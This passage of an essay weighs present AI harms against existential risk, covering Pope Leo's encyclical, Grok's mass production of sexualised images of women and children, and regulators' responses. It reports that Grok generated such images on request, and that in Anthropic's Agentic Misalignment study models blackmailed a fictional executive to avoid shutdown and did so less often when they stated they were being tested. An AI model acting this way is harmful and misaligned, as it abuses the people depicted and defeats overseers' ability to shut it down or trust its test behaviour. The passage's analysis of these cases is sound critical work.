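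Yet the encyclical includes a premise that doomers rely on. It describes AI systems as more "cultivated" than "built", because developers don't design every detail but create a framework in which the intelligence "grows". Training sets the billions of numbers inside a language model, so a developer can't explain each one the way an engineer can explain each bolt in a bridge. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a powerful system could end up with aims nobody chose or noticed, but Leo doesn't take the premise that far.

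One reader in the forum discussion *RTMH Pope Leo's Magnifica Humanitas on AI* recognised the metaphor from the book and regretted that nothing else in the book had made an impression on the Pope. But the metaphor may have reached the Vatican through Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had used it for years and spoke at the press conference that launched the encyclical.

Olah told the press conference that AI models were showing "evidence of introspection", according to UnHerd's *Pope Leo's encyclical fails to tackle the AI threat* (2026). Catholic philosophy holds that the human intellect grasps what things essentially are, while AI only connects pieces of data. UnHerd wanted a firmer answer to claims like Olah's, and argues that the encyclical treats this distinction too briefly to influence the debate over AI consciousness. However, whether AI is conscious has little to do with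 whether it's dangerous, since a program with no inner life could still help someone make a virus.

The best defence of Leo is that strong regulation would be useful whichever danger turns out to be worse. A government that can make a company give up profit for the common good can also make it delay a risky model. But a law that requires labels on AI images would do nothing about a model that deceives its testers, and legislators are unlikely to write a rule for a danger they haven't thought about.

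### What Grok did

Musk announced on Christmas Eve 2025 that Grok could edit images and video, according to The New York Times' *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem* (2026). Someone on X could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the edited picture publicly.

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok made and shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI* gives a higher estimate of 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. That total includes 23,000 images of children, about one every 41 seconds. The estimates are compatible, since the lower one is a minimum and counts only women.

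A smaller study shows how a low rate can produce numbers like that. Fortune (2026) reports that AI Forensics, a non-profit, examined 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January. About 2 percent showed someone who looked 18 or younger, and 30 images showed young or very young women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes. At that rate, 0.15 percent, every million images would include 1,500 like them. It's hard to tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old in a picture, so all these counts are approximate.

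Futurism (2026) reported that by 7 January users were also having Grok edit pictures of women to show them in swastika bikinis, and that one of the women was a Jewish Holocaust survivor. On 9 January X limited image editing to paying customers. That probably reduced the number of images, but paying customers could still use Grok to undress people in pictures, and Grok's separate website still produced graphic images for free.

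xAI, Musk's AI company, answered Fortune's questions with an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies". X was more forthcoming and said that it removed illegal material, suspended the accounts responsible and worked with the police. This treats Grok as a tool and the user as the wrongdoer, and there is something to be said for it. Nobody sues Adobe when someone makes a cruel picture in Photoshop, and most photo editing is harmless.

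But the comparison fails here, because Photoshop takes some skill and leaves the picture on the user's computer, while Grok made the picture in seconds and published it on a network that the same company ran. The Politic's *Undressed by Algorithm* calls the platform an "architect" of the abuse for similar reasons. The company could also have stopped most of the abuse by making Grok refuse requests to undress strangers, as other leading chatbots usually did.

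### How governments responded

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in several other countries began investigations. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 14 January X said it would stop Grok on X from putting real people in revealing clothes, including for paying users. The company made this change soon after the blocks and Ofcom's announcement, and only days after trying a paywall instead, so government pressure was probably a major reason for it.

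The US federal government did much less. On 19 January, Bloomberg Government's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported that Grok was still operating in the country with limited official intervention, although people had used it thousands of times an hour at the peak. Lawfare notes that some of the fiercest resistance to Musk came from Indonesia, Malaysia and the United Kingdom rather than from the members of Congress who present themselves as defenders of children online.

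On 13 January the Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue over sexually explicit deepfakes, but the bill still needed to pass the House. The documents for a House Judiciary Committee meeting on 4 February include the article by Conger and colleagues, so the committee had its figures. California's attorney general also opened an investigation, which made a state the most active American regulator.

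Part of the difficulty was legal. According to Lawfare, the First Amendment protects images of child abuse that aren't based on any real child, unless they are obscene. That protection shouldn't extend to someone who edits a photograph of a real girl. But federal law on child abuse images generally requires sexually explicit conduct, and a picture of a child in a bikini may not qualify, even if its purpose is obvious. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, but it gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a system for removing them.

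States might have filled these gaps, but President Trump had signed an order in December 2025 to discourage them from regulating AI. The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) argues that neither the Constitution nor Congress gives a president the power to override state AI laws in the way the order threatens. The order could still scare a legislature into dropping a bill, since even a weak federal lawsuit takes time and money to fight. But it exempted child safety laws from the national legislation it called for, so it was a poor reason for states not to act on the pictures of children.

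TikTok, which Pahwa wrote about in January 2025, is a useful comparison. In April 2024, large majorities of both parties in Congress voted to ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. The Supreme Court upheld the law the following January, but Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it. Congress can therefore act against a social network, but a law has little effect if the president declines to enforce it. Unlike TikTok's owner, Grok's owner was American, and he had spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump.

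By June 2026, when Pahwa's article on Musk appeared, Musk had become the world's first trillionaire through SpaceX's stock-market debut. SpaceX had bought xAI in February, so its new shareholders also bought a stake in Grok. According to Axios' *Elon Musk's age of impunity* (2026), Musk spent the eve of the share sale "stoking far-right culture wars" on X, and investors had learned over years of controversy to overlook behaviour that would disqualify other chief executives.

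McCormick (2026), in *Elon Musk's trillion dollars aren't real*, objects to treating Musk's fortune as a measure of power, because it is mostly shares and their price would collapse if he tried to sell them all. But Musk can use the shares without selling them, since they carry votes and banks accept them as security for loans. For Grok the votes matter more, because a chief executive whom shareholders can't remove has less reason to care what they think of the product. A government that can fine the company or block its service is then one of the few remaining checks.

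### Which harms should come first

Musk also complicates the argument about existential risk, because fear of extinction evidently doesn't make a developer careful about other harms. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute that asked AI companies to pause their largest experiments. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* quotes the letter as asking whether people should risk "loss of control of our civilization". Musk announced xAI that July. He has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 20 percent, but his company still released an image editor that would undress children.

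People who would put present harms first can point to Grok's victims without relying on a forecast, and a regulator can check whether the images have stopped. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that talk of extinction distracts from damage people can already see, and that long-range forecasts made with little confidence should carry little weight. It also argues that agreement among many experts doesn't strengthen the forecasts, because the experts may all share the same biases.

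There is also a political case for regulating today's AI products. A government that can't stop a chatbot from digitally undressing schoolgirls is unlikely to control a superintelligence. Regulating current products would give officials experience, staff and legal powers that they could use on later ones.

The case for putting catastrophe first is that people can't recover from extinction. Courts can compensate Grok's victims, however inadequately, and X can change the software. After an extinction, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake, so people have to take precautions before the danger is proven. The expected loss could also be far greater than any harm from AI so far. If AI had a 1 percent chance of killing all eight billion people, that loss would be 80 million lives.

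The weakness of that calculation is its 1 percent probability. If the probability were one in a million, the expected loss would be 8,000 lives, and we can't determine by experiment which figure is closer to the truth. But this doesn't justify treating the risk as zero, because someone who says that nobody can forecast AI ten years ahead can't also be confident that it will be safe.

*The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) describes "AI 2027", a detailed forecast in which a superintelligence kills people with biological weapons in mid-2030, as "at once fastidious and fan-fictional". But it presents the underlying concerns as harder to dismiss, because chatbots seem to have driven some users into psychotic episodes. No company set out to build a chatbot that encourages delusions, so if training produced one, it is a small, present-day example of the failure that doomers expect on a much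 larger scale.

Public attention moved away from extinction risk. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), which introduces an interview with Soares, notes that more than 30,000 experts signed the 2023 letter, and that the public then moved on and started using AI at work and at school. The public's loss of interest did not reduce the risk.

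Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people to test whether talk of extinction crowds out concern about present harms. Participants who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more in any case. The study can't show how legislators divide limited time between bills on the two kinds of risk, but it counts against the claim that the public can only worry about one at a time.

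Some experiments offer evidence for both sides of the dispute. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright, Larson et al., 2025), a study published by Anthropic, tested 16 leading models from several companies in simulated offices. In one scenario, a model that handles a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon. Many of the models, including a version of Grok, threatened to expose him. Some wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical before sending the threat. Direct instructions against such behaviour reduced blackmail but didn't eliminate it.

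That is worrying because teaching a model more about ethics wouldn't fix it. But the researchers deliberately left the models few other options, and the executive didn't exist. The blackmail shows that a model may harm someone to avoid being switched off, as doomers had long predicted, but it took place in a simulated office and doesn't show that a model could escape human control in a real one.

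Testing before release would also have helped with Grok. Anyone could have designed the test, which only required uploading a photograph of someone, asking for a bikini and checking the result. Testing for more explicit images of children is legally riskier, since a US developer that generates them could be committing a crime even if it does so only to test its safeguards. Britain proposed in November 2025 to let authorised testers do this. Blackmail is harder to test for because a model may behave better when it identifies the situation as a likely test. In the Anthropic study, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 percent of runs where its output stated that the situation was real, but in only about 7 percent of runs where its output stated that it was being tested.
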